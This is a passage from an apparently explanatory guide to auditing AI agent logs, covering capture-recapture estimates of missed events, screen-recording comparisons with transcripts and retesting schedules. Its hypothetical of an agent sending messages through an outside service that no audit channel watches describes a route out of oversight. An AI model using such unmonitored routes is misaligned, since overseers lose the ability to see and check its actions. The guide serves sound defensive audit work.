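Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The two channels together recorded 94 different events (90 + 80 − 76), so only about one event seems to be missing from both.

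The estimate assumes that an event missed by one channel is no more likely to be missed by the other. Suppose the agent also sent 30 messages through an outside service that neither channel monitors. The counts would still be 90, 80 and 76, and the estimate would still be 95, but the true total would be about 125. Qu and colleagues identify this kind of blind spot in their own system, where an agent may write to a remote service that the audit doesn't observe. The missing messages can't be calculated from the two channels' data, but a third source, such as the outside service's own records, could reveal them.

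### Comparing a screen recording with the transcript

None of these tests shows whether the log has the text that the user saw. *EnvOS* (2026), about auditing agents that operate a computer, distinguishes several kinds of evidence that are easy to confuse. A server's access log can show that it returned a page without proving that the agent received it, and a delivery record doesn't prove that the agent paid attention to it. The same caution applies to human users, so a tester needs evidence from the screen itself:

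1. Open a test account in each client, with a clock visible, and start a screen recording.
2. Run turns that are likely to cause differences: one with text before a tool call, one in which a plugin redacts the answer, one that the tester stops halfway, and one followed by a page refresh.
3. From the recording, list each message, when it appeared, and when it changed or vanished.
4. Compare this list with the stored transcript, again in both directions.

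In the second-by-second version of the quarterly report example, this comparison would reveal the two interim messages that are missing from the log of finished answers. If text is in the transcript but never appeared on the screen, the harness may have withheld the answer or a filter in the client may have blocked it.

The recording needs a frame rate high enough to capture every version of a preview. OpenClaw can refresh a preview every 75 milliseconds, so a recording at ten frames per second, with 100 milliseconds between frames, could miss a version. At 30 frames per second, the gap is 33 milliseconds. A missed version can make it hard to tell whether the client replaced a text or added to it, even though nobody could read a sentence in 75 milliseconds. For voice agents, the tester has to record the sound as well.

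A screen recording covers one client and only the visible part of its window. It wouldn't show, for example, that a phone notification kept the first version of a message after the chat had replaced it. It also can't prove that a user read the text, only that they could have.

### When to repeat the test

A passing result applies only to the versions and settings tested, so the tester should record them with the results. Zheng and colleagues call logging inside agent frameworks brittle because it needs constant updates as the frameworks change. Changing the model can also create gaps in the log, even if the harness stays the same. SWE-agent drops replies that contain several tool calls, so switching to a model that often sends several at once would presumably leave more gaps in its log.

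A reasonable routine combines a short test and a full test. In the short test, the operator sends one marked action down each path after every update to the harness, a client, a plugin or the model. This is enough to find a path whose actions are no longer logged at all. The full test, with interruptions and screen recordings, is worth repeating after a change to hooks, streaming, storage or the software that runs the model loop, and before the log has to support a new policy. Hosted products can change without the operator installing anything, so they also need the short test on a fixed schedule, perhaps weekly.

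A repeat test should use the same actions and the same independent source as the original. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that changing the instrumentation between runs changes the measuring apparatus. If the number of recorded terminal actions falls from 20 to 15 after an update, and the operator replaced the network monitor in the same week, they will have to run the old monitor again to find out which change caused the drop.
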